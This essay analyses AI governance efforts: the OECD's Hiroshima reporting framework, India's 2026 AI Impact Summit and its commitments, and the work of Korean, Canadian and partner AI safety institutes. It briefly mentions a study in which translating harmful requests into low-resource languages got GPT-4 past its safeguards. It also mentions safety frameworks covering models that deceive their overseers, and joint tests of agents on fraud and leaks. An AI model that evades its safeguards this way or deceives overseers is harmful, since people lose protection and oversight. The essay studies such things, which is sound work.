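The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires an organisation to answer every question, attest that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least every 12 months. OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, has left no question blank and has provided working links, but they do not assess whether the answers are true. They publish every report in full.

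Organisations that complete the process are listed online under a "HAIP Brand", which the OECD stresses is neither an endorsement nor a certificate. The OECD can remove an organisation from the list for failing to report for more than a year, giving inaccurate information, or acting in a way that contradicts its report. Removal on either of the last two grounds is the framework's only penalty for breaking a promise. OECD staff don't examine the substance of reports, so someone outside the OECD would have to notice the contradiction.

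### Who has reported

Participation has grown, though the counts measure different things at different dates.

| Date | Count |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2025 | 13 companies commit to report |
| April 2025 | 19 first reports |
| September 2025 | 20 reports in the OECD's analysis |
| December 2025 | 25 reports, completing the first round |
| May 2026 | More than 50 organisations pledge to use version 2.0 |
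| 30 November 2026 | 35 reports since version 2.0 |

All 13 companies that committed to reporting at the launch, listed in Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*, have done so, although Amazon reported six months after the first deadline. The organisations that pledged in May 2026 have a weaker record so far, with only about 20 of them having a report on the OECD's list by the end of November.

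Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have reported in both rounds, and Google did so in at least the first. Canada's Cohere joined in the second. Meta and xAI have never reported. France's Mistral AI pledged to report but had not done so by the end of November. Participants also include organisations far removed from frontier AI development, such as a Korean preparatory school and RATP, which runs the Paris metro.

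Host countries seem to recruit their own companies. Nine of the 25 first-round reports came from Japan, more than from any other country, and none came from France. In 2026 France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of version 2.0, and ten French organisations reported, more than from any other country. A middle power can evidently persuade firms that want good relations with its government to report. But none has been able to bring in Meta or xAI, whose absence matters more than the participation of these firms.

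At least 15 of the first 25 organisations have reported again. Nine, including Amazon and SoftBank, have passed the 12-month limit without doing so.

### What the OECD found in the first round

Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025), in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, analysed the first 20 reports for the OECD and called their insights preliminary. Developers of highly capable models said they had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger firms concentrated on risks to society as a whole, and smaller ones on risks in their own sector. Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to businesses disclosed such information mostly in contracts. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* says few had adopted watermarks or similar ways of marking AI-generated content. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*,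 noticed that companies often cited EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI.

This is a useful description of what 20 organisations chose to say about themselves. It cannot support the OECD's claim that transparency is becoming "a norm, not an exception", because companies that dislike transparency did not volunteer. Meta and xAI are missing from the sample, so it is weak evidence of the industry's habits.

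Bogen and colleagues examined 24 reports and found that most organisations did not distinguish clearly between what they already did and what they planned or were trying out. The organisations described programmes for attacking their own models to find weaknesses but rarely gave error rates or test results. OpenAI was more concrete about GPT-4o, reporting that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had examined it before launch. Its report linked to another document for the testers' findings.

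The reports also varied too much in length and scope to compare easily. They ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen covered the whole company, ten combined company policy with details of particular models, and one focused on models.

### One question, three answers

The first question on the form asks how an organisation defines and classifies AI risks, including those it considers unreasonable. A reader would expect to learn here when a developer would hold back a model. Three leading developers answered the question in April 2025.

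| Developer | Answer | What a reader still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model that reaches "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them before further development | What a model must be able to do to count as High or Critical |
| Google | Its safety framework sets "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse and for models that deceive their overseers | The levels themselves, and whether reaching one stops a release |
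| Anthropic | One sentence directing the reader to a section of its own website | Everything, until the reader opens the website |

Readers can compare the two companies' reports up to a point. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) states a condition for release. Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a critical level, and lists safeguards that Google may apply. A customer could reasonably ask Google whether it would ever hold a model back. But the reports don't show whether OpenAI's "High" is stricter than Google's "Critical", because neither company specifies the ability or score that marks the boundary.

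Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) contains almost no information itself. Most of the answers in all seven sections refer the reader to the company's "Transparency Hub". This is defensible, because Anthropic had already published its safety policy at much greater length, and a short summary might have been less accurate. The links worked, so the report met the OECD's rules. But Anthropic would have published the same policy without the framework.

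Changes in practice are even harder to detect. On 15 April 2025, the day it submitted this report, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework. The new version no longer tracked persuasion as a severe risk, and it allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In its answer to the first question, OpenAI described the current policy but did not mention that it had just made these changes.

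Anthropic's answer had the opposite weakness, because it linked to material the company can change. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises people had relied on. By July Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page described the new arrangement, with one policy for legal compliance and another for voluntary safety measures. Someone who followed the link from the April 2025 report would therefore have found a policy newer than the report.

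The OECD lists no report from Anthropic between April 2025 and October 2026. In that period, Anthropic made one of the most contested changes to any developer's safety policy, and journalists and bloggers brought it to public attention. The OECD can ask for extra submissions between annual reports, and this change was an obvious occasion for one.

### Version 2.0

The OECD revised the questionnaire after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026, alongside a G7 ministers' meeting, and demonstrated it at its own ministerial meeting on 2 June. The OECD (2026) said the new form was simpler and more structured, and covered newer technology such as AI agents. Model developers, application developers and companies that only use AI now each see the questions most relevant to them. Organisations can also refer to entries in an OECD catalogue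 of testing tools instead of describing each tool themselves.

These changes address complaints from the first round. TELUS Digital, a Canadian services company, had marked several sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems, and companies had told the OECD they weren't sure whether to write as developers or as users. Separate questions for each role should make the reports easier to write and similar companies easier to compare.

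Bogen and colleagues published other proposals for the new form in January, in time for the revision. They wanted more quantitative measures, and disclosure by organisations of which parts of a report an outsider had audited, when, and with what result. Neither proposal appears among the OECD's announced changes. The OECD still does not review or verify reports. Its stated priority was to attract more organisations, especially small and medium-sized ones, and it has done that.

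Making the forms easier shifts the framework away from the problem of frontier AI. A French start-up and its customers may benefit a great deal when it writes down its risk policy for the first time. But start-ups like this do not build the models that worried the governments at Bletchley, and easier forms do not make OpenAI or Google disclose more.

Organisations had to report by 1 September 2026 to be included in the OECD's next review. The OECD published 31 reports on 2 October and four more in November, but that autumn it still listed the review as forthcoming. The first review came out five months after the first deadline, so at a similar pace the next would appear in early 2027.

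### What companies gain from reporting

Participating companies most often say they benefited from having to get technical, legal and executive staff to agree on who was responsible for what and which words to use when answering the questions. University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 of the first 19 organisations, most of them Japanese. Many of those companies valued this work as much as the finished report, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an article on the OECD's website. The framework has changed what a company does if, for example, the company discovers while filling in the form that nobody is in charge of handling incidents and then appoints someone.

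The benefit is believable, and I expect it to be larger in companies that had no AI policy to start with. But the evidence comes from participants who volunteered and had reason to justify the effort, and the published accounts include no named example of a company appointing someone, running a new test or delaying a product as a result. Anthropic's report consists mostly of links, so it cannot have taken much coordination.

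The second claimed benefit is trust. Customers could compare suppliers' reports, and a supplier with good practices would win business. This works only if customers know the reports exist. Bogen and colleagues surveyed 110 people from the AI community, a group more likely than most buyers to follow such frameworks. About half had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. Companies that use AI were among the least likely to see it as relevant to them.

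Incentives to report were weak even for the 17 organisations in the task force that shaped the framework, and fewer than half of them submitted a report in the first round. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments in the Friends Group could count a good report in a company's favour when they buy AI systems. Japan could start with its own ministries' purchases, without a treaty or agreement from Washington. The approach would also apply the main argument for middle powers pooling their markets, since a large supplier would find it hard to ignore 66 governments asking for the same report.

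### Disclosure that worked

Disclosure rules have changed companies' behaviour before. In 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the US Congress required factories to report their annual releases of more than 300 toxic chemicals. The law set no limit on the releases, and the figures were largely the companies' own estimates. But factories had to report the pounds of each chemical they released, so local newspapers could work out which plants polluted most. In June 1988, as the first reports fell due, the chemical company Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90% by the end of 1992.

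The American inventory suggests that self-reported information can influence companies even when officials do not verify most of it, if outsiders can compare the figures. The Hiroshima reports mostly contain descriptions, which are much harder to compare. The inventory was also compulsory, so factory owners who expected to look bad could not stay out of it, whereas Meta and xAI have stayed out of the framework.

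When researchers presented a draft scoring system in Tokyo in June 2025, several participants objected strongly, arguing that scores would punish honesty and discourage companies from joining. The concern is reasonable, since a company that reports five incidents may be better at finding them than one that reports none. But even without scores, a developer could state whether an outside body tested its latest model before release, how many days the testers had, and whether the results delayed the launch. Customers, journalists and rival companies would draw their own conclusions.

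### Whether anything changed

Frontier developers wrote fuller safety policies while the framework was running. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published and updated more complete ones, and linked this to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU. Meta and xAI have never submitted a Hiroshima report. If reporting to the OECD had been the main cause, we would expect the companies that reported to have improved their policies more than those two. The comparison is crude, with only five companies, but it suggests that binding law was the stronger influence.

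Anthropic's description of its policies fits this. It calls one of its two policies its compliance framework for California's Senate Bill 53 and lists the Hiroshima code among several "related commitments". The institute also found weaknesses in the new policies that resemble the gaps in the Hiroshima reports. Some policies lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

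The framework might still affect developers indirectly, because officials who draft reporting laws can reuse its questions, and a company that has already answered them has less reason to complain about the cost. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which welcomed the first reports, urged the G7 in June 2025 to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law.

On the three-part test, the framework does best on continuation. Four G7 presidencies have supported it, the OECD supplies the staff, and most first-round organisations submitted a second report. That is a stronger record than most summits have, and the framework, unlike the Singapore Consensus, does not depend on a single host. But companies can easily let their participation lapse, as Amazon and SoftBank did in the second round.

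There is not enough evidence that the OECD reporting framework changes what frontier developers do. The strongest evidence is of better internal organisation at smaller companies, and it comes from the companies' own accounts. Sceptics would expect this from a process that companies can satisfy with a page of links. Advocates of repeated meetings can answer that two rounds are too few to judge.

Outsiders can check the framework only in part. Anyone can see who reported, when, and in what words, and can hold a company to a specific statement, such as OpenAI's condition for releasing a "High" model. They can't do this with vague answers, and the OECD will not check the answers for them. The next review could improve on this with little effort. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each reported twice, so the OECD could list what each company changed between 2025 and 2026 and ask it why. If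 a company answered that filling in the questionnaire had exposed a gap, and showed how it closed it, that would be the first good evidence that the framework had affected a frontier developer.

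## Did India's AI Impact Summit leave commitments behind?

India hosted the fourth global AI summit in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, described in its background note an urgent need to move from aspirations to "concrete, measurable impact". The summit produced a declaration that now has 92 endorsers, a set of voluntary initiatives and promises from thirteen companies, but most of these commitments still offer little to measure.

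### Why India moved from safety to impact

At Bletchley and Seoul, governments had mainly discussed how to keep the most capable models safe. India wanted to discuss how countries that don't build such models can use them in hospitals, schools, farms and courts. It had practical reasons. India generates nearly 20% of the world's data but has about 3% of its data-centre capacity, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026). It also has 22 officially recognised languages, while developers have worked mostly in English. During the summit the government announced eight Indian models built for those languages, according to *Notes from the AI Governance Center* (Casovan).

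Hosting the first summit of the series in a developing country also gave India a diplomatic opportunity. It offered itself as an alternative to both the EU, which has a binding AI law, and the United States, which rejects global rules. In *India AI Summit*, published by the Indian think tank CPPR, Varsha Radhakrishnan says she thinks India's position is closer to the American one, because India emphasised opportunity much more than risk and did not promote binding regulation.

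More than 100 countries sent delegations to the summit. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) put attendance at 300,000 people, while Singh and colleagues put it at about 600,000. Indian officials wanted a large event so that ordinary engineers and students could hear the leading figures in AI. The leaders of France, Brazil and Spain came, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. However, *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* quotes one participant who called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent" because the summit coincided with Chinese New Year. Attendees told NBC News (*India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, 2026) that fewer policymakers were there than at earlier summits. Brookings, whose researchers took part, thought it was more of a trade show than a policy conference.

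### What the signatories agreed to

The New Delhi Declaration, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with a list of endorsers, has a section for each of seven pillars: skills, access to services, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, sharing AI resources, and economic growth and social good. In most sections, the signatories affirm that something matters and then "take note" of a voluntary initiative. In diplomatic language, a government that takes note of a document acknowledges it without supporting or joining it.

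The signatories made clear that the declaration is not legally binding, using the word "voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times. They accepted no duty, deadline or cost. The strongest wording is in the section on energy, where they recognise that a set of voluntary principles "would guide us" towards efficient systems. In the conclusion they say they remain committed, but only to "advancing our shared aspirations".

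The declaration comes closest to the subject of the earlier summits in its section on "Secure and Trusted AI". The signatories call secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational" to public trust. They recognise the importance of security, voluntary industry-led measures, and policies that leave room for innovation. On possible dangers, they say only that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important. The declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "harm", or any reference to the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio presented in New Delhi.

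The change from "safety" to "security" matters because security usually means protecting a system from attackers, while safety also covers harm that a system causes without any attacker. For example, the New Delhi wording is relevant to Hugging Face's defences against the July attack but has little bearing on how OpenAI ran the test that led to it.

Officials had settled the text before the summit opened. On 10 February, nine days before the leaders met, EU officials sent member states a "revised" draft (Council of the EU, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). Apart from the list of endorsers, the final version differs from that draft only in spelling, grammar and punctuation. Ministers and campaigners who used the summit to ask for stronger action on safety were therefore too late to influence the declaration. The draft doesn't show whether governments had removed references to safety in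 earlier rounds of negotiation.

The declaration does not mention transparency or data about how people use AI, though Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, welcomed its emphasis on both. Companies promised the usage data in a separate document.

### Counting the signatures

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said during the summit that he expected at least 70 signatories to the New Delhi Declaration, according to Time. Nolan (2026) reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that delegates expected the declaration on Friday 20 February, but it appeared late on Saturday. The wording had not changed, so the extra day was probably spent collecting signatures. More countries joined later, so published totals differ.

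| Date in 2026 | Countries | Organisations | Total | Newly added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February | 86 | 2 | 88 | |
| 21–24 February | 87 | 2 | 89 | Bangladesh |
| 24 February | 89 | 2 | 91 | Costa Rica, Guatemala |
| By 31 May | 90 | 2 | 92 | Colombia |

The two organisations that joined the New Delhi Declaration are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) gave the breakdown of signatories for 21 February, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) named the three countries that joined next. The intermediate list of 89 signatories still appears in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026).

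Sources used the figure 89 for two different counts. *The Big Picture*, from the American consultancy The Asia Group, counted 89 countries and organisations together, which matches the list after Bangladesh joined. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported 89 countries and the EU, which matches the list of 24 February without the UN agency. Reports of 91 or 92 countries mistakenly include the organisations.

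The endorsers include both Russia and Ukraine, and both Iran and Israel. All 27 EU members signed, but only 12 African countries did, and South Africa, Nigeria, Pakistan, Turkey and Argentina are missing. These absences are noticeable for a summit meant to represent the Global South.

The total still fits the sceptics' prediction that declarations will gain signatories because signing requires nothing of them. A year earlier, about sixty countries and blocs had signed the Paris statement, which at least mentioned safety.

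### What the American signature meant

The United States had refused to sign in Paris, so its endorsement in New Delhi was the summit's main diplomatic surprise. Its position on global rules had not changed. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, led the American delegation, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He told the other governments, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

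Kratsios gave his reasons in the same speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He criticised the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance for maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear" and advised governments against joining international efforts that were purely symbolic or took away their self-determination. He welcomed the summits' move from "safety" to "action" to "impact" but doubted that the change was much more than cosmetic.

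He then offered American technology. The United States would include partner countries' own AI companies in its export packages, open new AI programmes at its development and export banks, and send technical volunteers through the Peace Corps. He also announced a standards initiative for AI agents, which the Singapore scientists mentioned in their July report. The initiative may matter more for safety than anything in the declaration, but it is a US programme that other governments do not control.

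Brookings suggested that the endorsement might show some American openness to voluntary cooperation. It noted that Kratsios had also spoken of a need for regulatory frameworks, though he was talking about winning the American public's trust. The Trusted AI Commons, a shared library of testing tools, is a better test of that openness. Although the library is voluntary and non-binding, and the United States had endorsed the declaration recognising it, the country was not among the library's 22 country endorsers in February, according to CPPR.

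American interests in India may explain the signature better. India joined Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain coalition, on the sidelines of the summit, and Nolan saw this as a significant warming of relations after friction over India's purchases of Russian oil. Refusing to sign would have embarrassed India and gained the United States nothing, because the declaration imposed no obligations. China, which had signed at Bletchley and Paris, also had little reason to refuse.

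Singh and colleagues see the American and Chinese signatures as proof that India balanced divergent approaches to AI. India did get both countries to sign, which France had not managed. But a host that has to leave out safety to bring in both powers cannot use their presence to make progress on safety. Advocates of repeated meetings need an example of both powers accepting something that one of them would prefer to avoid.

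### The voluntary initiatives

Each pillar had a working group, and most of the groups produced an initiative that governments could join separately. The declaration doesn't name anyone to run these initiatives.

| Initiative | What it offers | Who runs or supports it | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Voluntary principles for wider access to basic AI resources such as computing power and data | 25 countries and organisations | Text published |
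| Global AI Impact Commons | An online collection of AI projects that have worked | India's working group on economic growth and social good | Website open in April, without a permanent institution |
| Trusted AI Commons | Shared tools and benchmarks for testing AI | Secretariat in India; 22 countries and UNICEF | Framework published |
| International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Links between research institutions | The participating institutions | Founding document published |
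| Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI | Cooperation on AI for under-represented communities | 20 countries and UNICEF | Text published |
| Principles on skilling and reskilling | Guidance on preparing workers for AI | 24 countries | Text published |
| Principles on resilient and efficient AI | Guidance on saving energy and water | India and other signatories | Text published |
| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | Data on AI use and tests in more languages | 13 companies | Usage data due by the 2027 summit |

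Endorsing the declaration did not mean joining these initiatives. The charter, the Trusted AI Commons and the skilling principles each attracted about a quarter as many endorsers as the declaration. In late May, IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* listed at least twelve summit documents. Judging by their titles, none was a report on what an initiative had done, although three months is a short time in which to produce one.

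The Trusted AI Commons is the most relevant to safety. It would collect benchmarks, auditing tools, methods for reducing bias and frameworks for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Countries could adapt the tools to their own laws. Radhakrishnan gives the example of a government like Tanzania's, which would benefit from ready-made benchmarks when checking whether an AI system it is buying treats people fairly. India hosts a small secretariat, and a steering group is meant to meet twice a year. No member has to use the tools or report anything.

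The working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" proposed an "AI Safety Commons", which governments approved as the Trusted AI Commons. The programme for one of the group's events, CeRAI's *IndiaAI Impact Summit 2026*, used the original name for both the keynote and a panel on the Global South. The library could contain the same tools under either name, so the change may have made no practical difference, but the original name does show that Indian organisers had been comfortable with the word "safety".

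The Global AI Impact Commons describes AI projects in a standard format, including the money and staff each one required. One entry is Adalat AI, a system used in Indian courtrooms. Courts in many African countries could adopt it fairly easily because it needs few resources and those countries share India's common-law tradition, and some are piloting it. Singh and colleagues warn that the collection will become unreliable unless someone keeps checking and updating it, which requires a permanent institution and stable funding. They also want it to include failures. A minister using it now could learn which projects succeeded but not how often similar projects failed.

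The principles on efficient AI apply to India itself. Companies announced more than $200 billion of investment in the country around the summit, much of it for data centres. Each megawatt of data-centre capacity uses about 25.5 million litres of water a year, and Indian data centres may use 358 billion litres in 2030, up from 150 billion in 2025. Adarsh Ranjan, one of Singh's co-authors, found that India had no binding sustainability requirements for these facilities, although it had signed principles that favour saving water. India could give the principles some effect without any other country's agreement by making efficiency a condition of building data centres.

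### What thirteen companies promised

The thirteen signatories of the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and the Indian company Sarvam AI. They promised to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems, which could help governments study the effects on jobs and productivity. They also promised to strengthen testing in under-represented languages and cultural settings. According to The Asia Group, the usage data are due by the next summit, and companies can report their progress through channels such as the OECD's Hiroshima framework.

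Leading signatories were already doing part of what the first promise covers. Anthropic had published data on the use of its Claude models since February 2025, and OpenAI released a large study of ChatGPT use that September. The promise could still change the behaviour of companies that had published nothing comparable. It would be most useful if all thirteen signatories used the same categories of work, because a labour ministry could then combine their figures, but it does not require this.

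The second promise looks more likely to produce something new. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) called it the first of its kind. It also matters more for safety than its wording suggests. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and OpenAI's GPT-4 complied far more often than it did in English. A company that tested its safeguards in Hindi or Swahili could find weaknesses that English tests miss. But according to Global Government Forum, the companies can choose their own tools and methods, so one could keep the promise by testing only whether its model translates well.

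Neither promise deals with cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. Stuart Russell, who had helped plan the Singapore meeting, told Nolan it was a good sign "that there were any commitments at all" and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors with more urgency than ever, but that the official outcome did not include them. IndiaAI's list does include a document on child safety, but neither the declaration nor the companies' commitments mention it.

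The Hiroshima framework is a weak way to follow up on these promises, because Meta has never reported to it and Amazon has let its participation lapse. If OpenAI and Anthropic include their New Delhi promises in their next reports, readers can at least compare those promises with what the companies say they did.

### Applying the test

The declaration fails all three parts of the test for lasting coordination. Only the collection of signatures has continued since February. No government promised to do anything, so the declaration requires no change in conduct and leaves nothing to check.

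The Trusted AI Commons has the best chance of continuing, because it has a secretariat and a schedule of meetings. But there is no evidence yet that a government has tested or rejected a system because of it. Publishing the steering group's minutes and a record of which governments use the tools would let outsiders judge it, and would take India very little effort. Outsiders can also inspect the Impact Commons, but the people who know most about each project have an interest in presenting it as a success.

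The companies' promises, at least those about usage data, are the easiest to check. In June 2027 anyone will be able to count how many of the thirteen have published some since the summit. It will be harder to tell whether they would have done so anyway, especially for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had started earlier. New data from Meta or Amazon, or a published test showing that a model's safeguards fail in an Indian language, would be better evidence that the summit changed what a developer does.

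### Did including more countries weaken safety?

One view of the New Delhi summit is that including the Global South pushed safety off the agenda, because most developing countries had other priorities. Singh and colleagues counted references to AI safety in the four main summit texts and found 15 in Bletchley's, 14 in Seoul's, 6 in Paris's and none in New Delhi's. According to Dawn, critics found the New Delhi text too generic to protect the public.

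The counts show that references to safety declined, but not why. France, a rich country with its own model developer, had already cut them by more than half. In India, the working group for safe and trusted AI designed a library for the Global South and called it a safety library. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting strict rules, which also suggests that developing countries care about safety. The United States objected most openly to the word. Without the earlier drafts, nobody outside the negotiations can tell who wanted it removed, but the need for an American signature seems at least as good an explanation as the interests of developing countries.

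The other judgement is that most countries come to these meetings because they want access to AI and the capacity to use it. Brookings describes a widespread fear that cost, regulation or unsuitable systems will exclude them. Casovan heard languages discussed in almost every session she attended. A government whose hospitals have no working AI systems will not send its best officials to discuss whether a future model might escape its developers' control, but it might send them to get computing time, and they could then take part in the rest of the agenda.

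This argument has a good precedent in environmental diplomacy. In 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol to cut the production of gases that destroy the ozone layer. India and China stayed out because substitutes were expensive. In 1990 richer countries agreed to set up a fund to cover developing countries' costs. China then joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and both accepted binding limits.

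The New Delhi summit produced no such exchange. The charter encourages access but doesn't commit anyone to supply chips or money, and the signatories made no safety commitments in return. The American export programmes did include financing, but for buying American systems. A middle power that wanted to combine access and safety could, for example, offer computing time to countries that agree to report serious AI incidents. Europe's shared supercomputers would be one place to start.

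### What passes to Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates the one in 2028, according to the Emirati newspaper The National (2026). The New Delhi signatories didn't mention either summit in their declaration, whereas the governments at Bletchley had promised in theirs to meet again. The New Delhi signatories also set no date for reviewing the initiatives. The Swiss will inherit the platforms India started, a broad list of signatories and one deadline, for the companies' usage data.

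Tejas Bharadwaj, another of Singh's co-authors, proposes that Switzerland begin by clarifying what governments mean by "trustworthy" AI and what a company would have to do to comply. He also suggests discussing an institution like CERN that would audit models for countries and start-ups that can't afford to do it themselves. Its members would need to agree to fund it. CERN's founders signed a convention in 1953 under which member states contribute based on their national income, whereas no government has to pay anything towards the New Delhi initiatives. The Swiss could test interest in such an institution before June by asking the 22 countries behind the Trusted AI Commons what each would contribute.

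## Do the institutes of South Korea and Canada keep working between summits?

Unlike most of the initiatives that India started in February 2026, AI safety institutes have permanent staff, who can test models and write guidance between summits. South Korea and Canada each opened an institute in November 2024, six months after governments at the Seoul summit agreed to link such bodies in a network. Donald Trump returned to the presidency two months later, so nearly all of the two institutes' work has taken place without strong American support.

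### A network without its first chair

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. All except the United States, and arguably the United Kingdom, are middle powers. The first chair, Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the American institute, resigned after Trump's inauguration. The post stayed vacant until the members met in Vancouver in July 2025 and elected Oliver Ilott, director of the British institute, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair*.

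In Vancouver the members also argued about the Network's name. The American and British institutes had both dropped "safety" from their own names, and they proposed replacing it with "standards" or "security" in the Network's name. Japan, Singapore and South Korea wanted to keep it. In San Diego that December the members settled on the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) cited a draft document that called the change a "re-focus". Britain became the Network's coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British institute already had a new interim director by then, so it helped that the coordinating role now belonged to a government rather than one person.

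The Network's new name reflects uncertainty about its purpose, because an institute can measure what a model does without judging whether the result is dangerous. In San Diego, the members did not settle whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", an explanation of how the ability it measures could lead to harm. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists this as one of five open questions, alongside eight points of agreement. The members agreed, for example, that testers should decide in advance what they want to find out, publish enough detail for others to repeat the work, and consider how safeguards perform in different languages.

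Britain committed to turning these points into detailed guidance during 2026. In April its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the guidance would appear in July, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The Network finished it on time and met in Seoul in July, alongside a large machine-learning conference. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document, which covers how outside testers should choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, bring out a model's full ability and record what they did. It builds on guidance from the US agency NIST.

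Three institutes had also written papers on questions left open in San Diego. Singapore's institute explained how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it. France's advised testers with little time or money to start by identifying the decision their results should inform. Canada's argued for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation while withholding material that could help someone build a weapon or get around a model's safeguards.

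The Network has a better record of follow-up than any of the summits. It set itself questions in December, answered several by July and met a public deadline. Its meetings in Vancouver, San Diego and Seoul all took place alongside research conferences that many participants would have attended anyway, so they did not depend on a politician wanting to host a summit.

### What the joint tests found

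The members have also tested models together. American staff helped lead the first joint test, in November 2024, and the Network ran another in February 2025. Every member except the United States took part in the next, in mid-2025. It was the Network's largest to date and examined AI agents, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

Singapore led the part of the joint agent test that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers gave two models about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Korean. France and Kenya contributed new tasks, and six members, including Canada and South Korea, translated the material and checked the results in their languages. The agents behaved safely in about 40% of the English tasks. In an earlier joint test, which used ordinary conversations, the best pass rates reached about 99%. The tests differed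 in models, topics and size, so the gap suggests agents are harder to make safe but does not measure how much harder.

Two other models graded the agents, and human reviewers disagreed with them about 23% and 28% of the time. In most languages the grading models were too lenient. These errors matter to small institutes, which can't afford to pay people to read thousands of transcripts.

Britain led the part on cyberattacks. The EU AI Office, Australia and the British institute ran two openly available models on two public sets of hacking tasks and varied the settings. One model did worse as the testers increased the randomness of its output, while the other barely changed. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process produced almost no extra successes. The testers also found software bugs in 13–40% of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may understate what the models can do.

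The members were studying their own methods more than the models, and published the results without naming the models. Researchers can still learn a lot from the report, but a hospital choosing between two suppliers can't tell which one's model leaked more. Using public benchmarks and open models also avoided the problem Bucknall and colleagues raised about rivals sharing dangerous evaluations. The Network's joint tests therefore show that friendly governments can compare methods, but provide little evidence about whether they would share their most sensitive tests.

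### What the Seoul summit and APEC produced

South Korea's largest effect on AI companies may date from before the American turn. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included the leading American developers, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, stating what level of risk it considered intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

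In 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks, all of them signatories. Eight of the twenty signatories, including all three from China, had therefore not kept the simplest promise, which was to publish a framework. xAI published only a draft by the deadline and finished it that August.

Still, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published such policies before the summit, and Google DeepMind did so only a few days before. The other nine followed after promising to in Seoul. The promise probably explains part of this, because it had a deadline and anyone could see who had missed it. But the Seoul summit had American support, and Britain co-hosted it with South Korea, so it is weak evidence of what a middle power can achieve alone.

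The promise to hold back a model that a company can't make safe has fared worse, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened the parts of their frameworks that dealt with it. Both still have published frameworks, so someone who only checked for those documents would conclude that they had kept their word.

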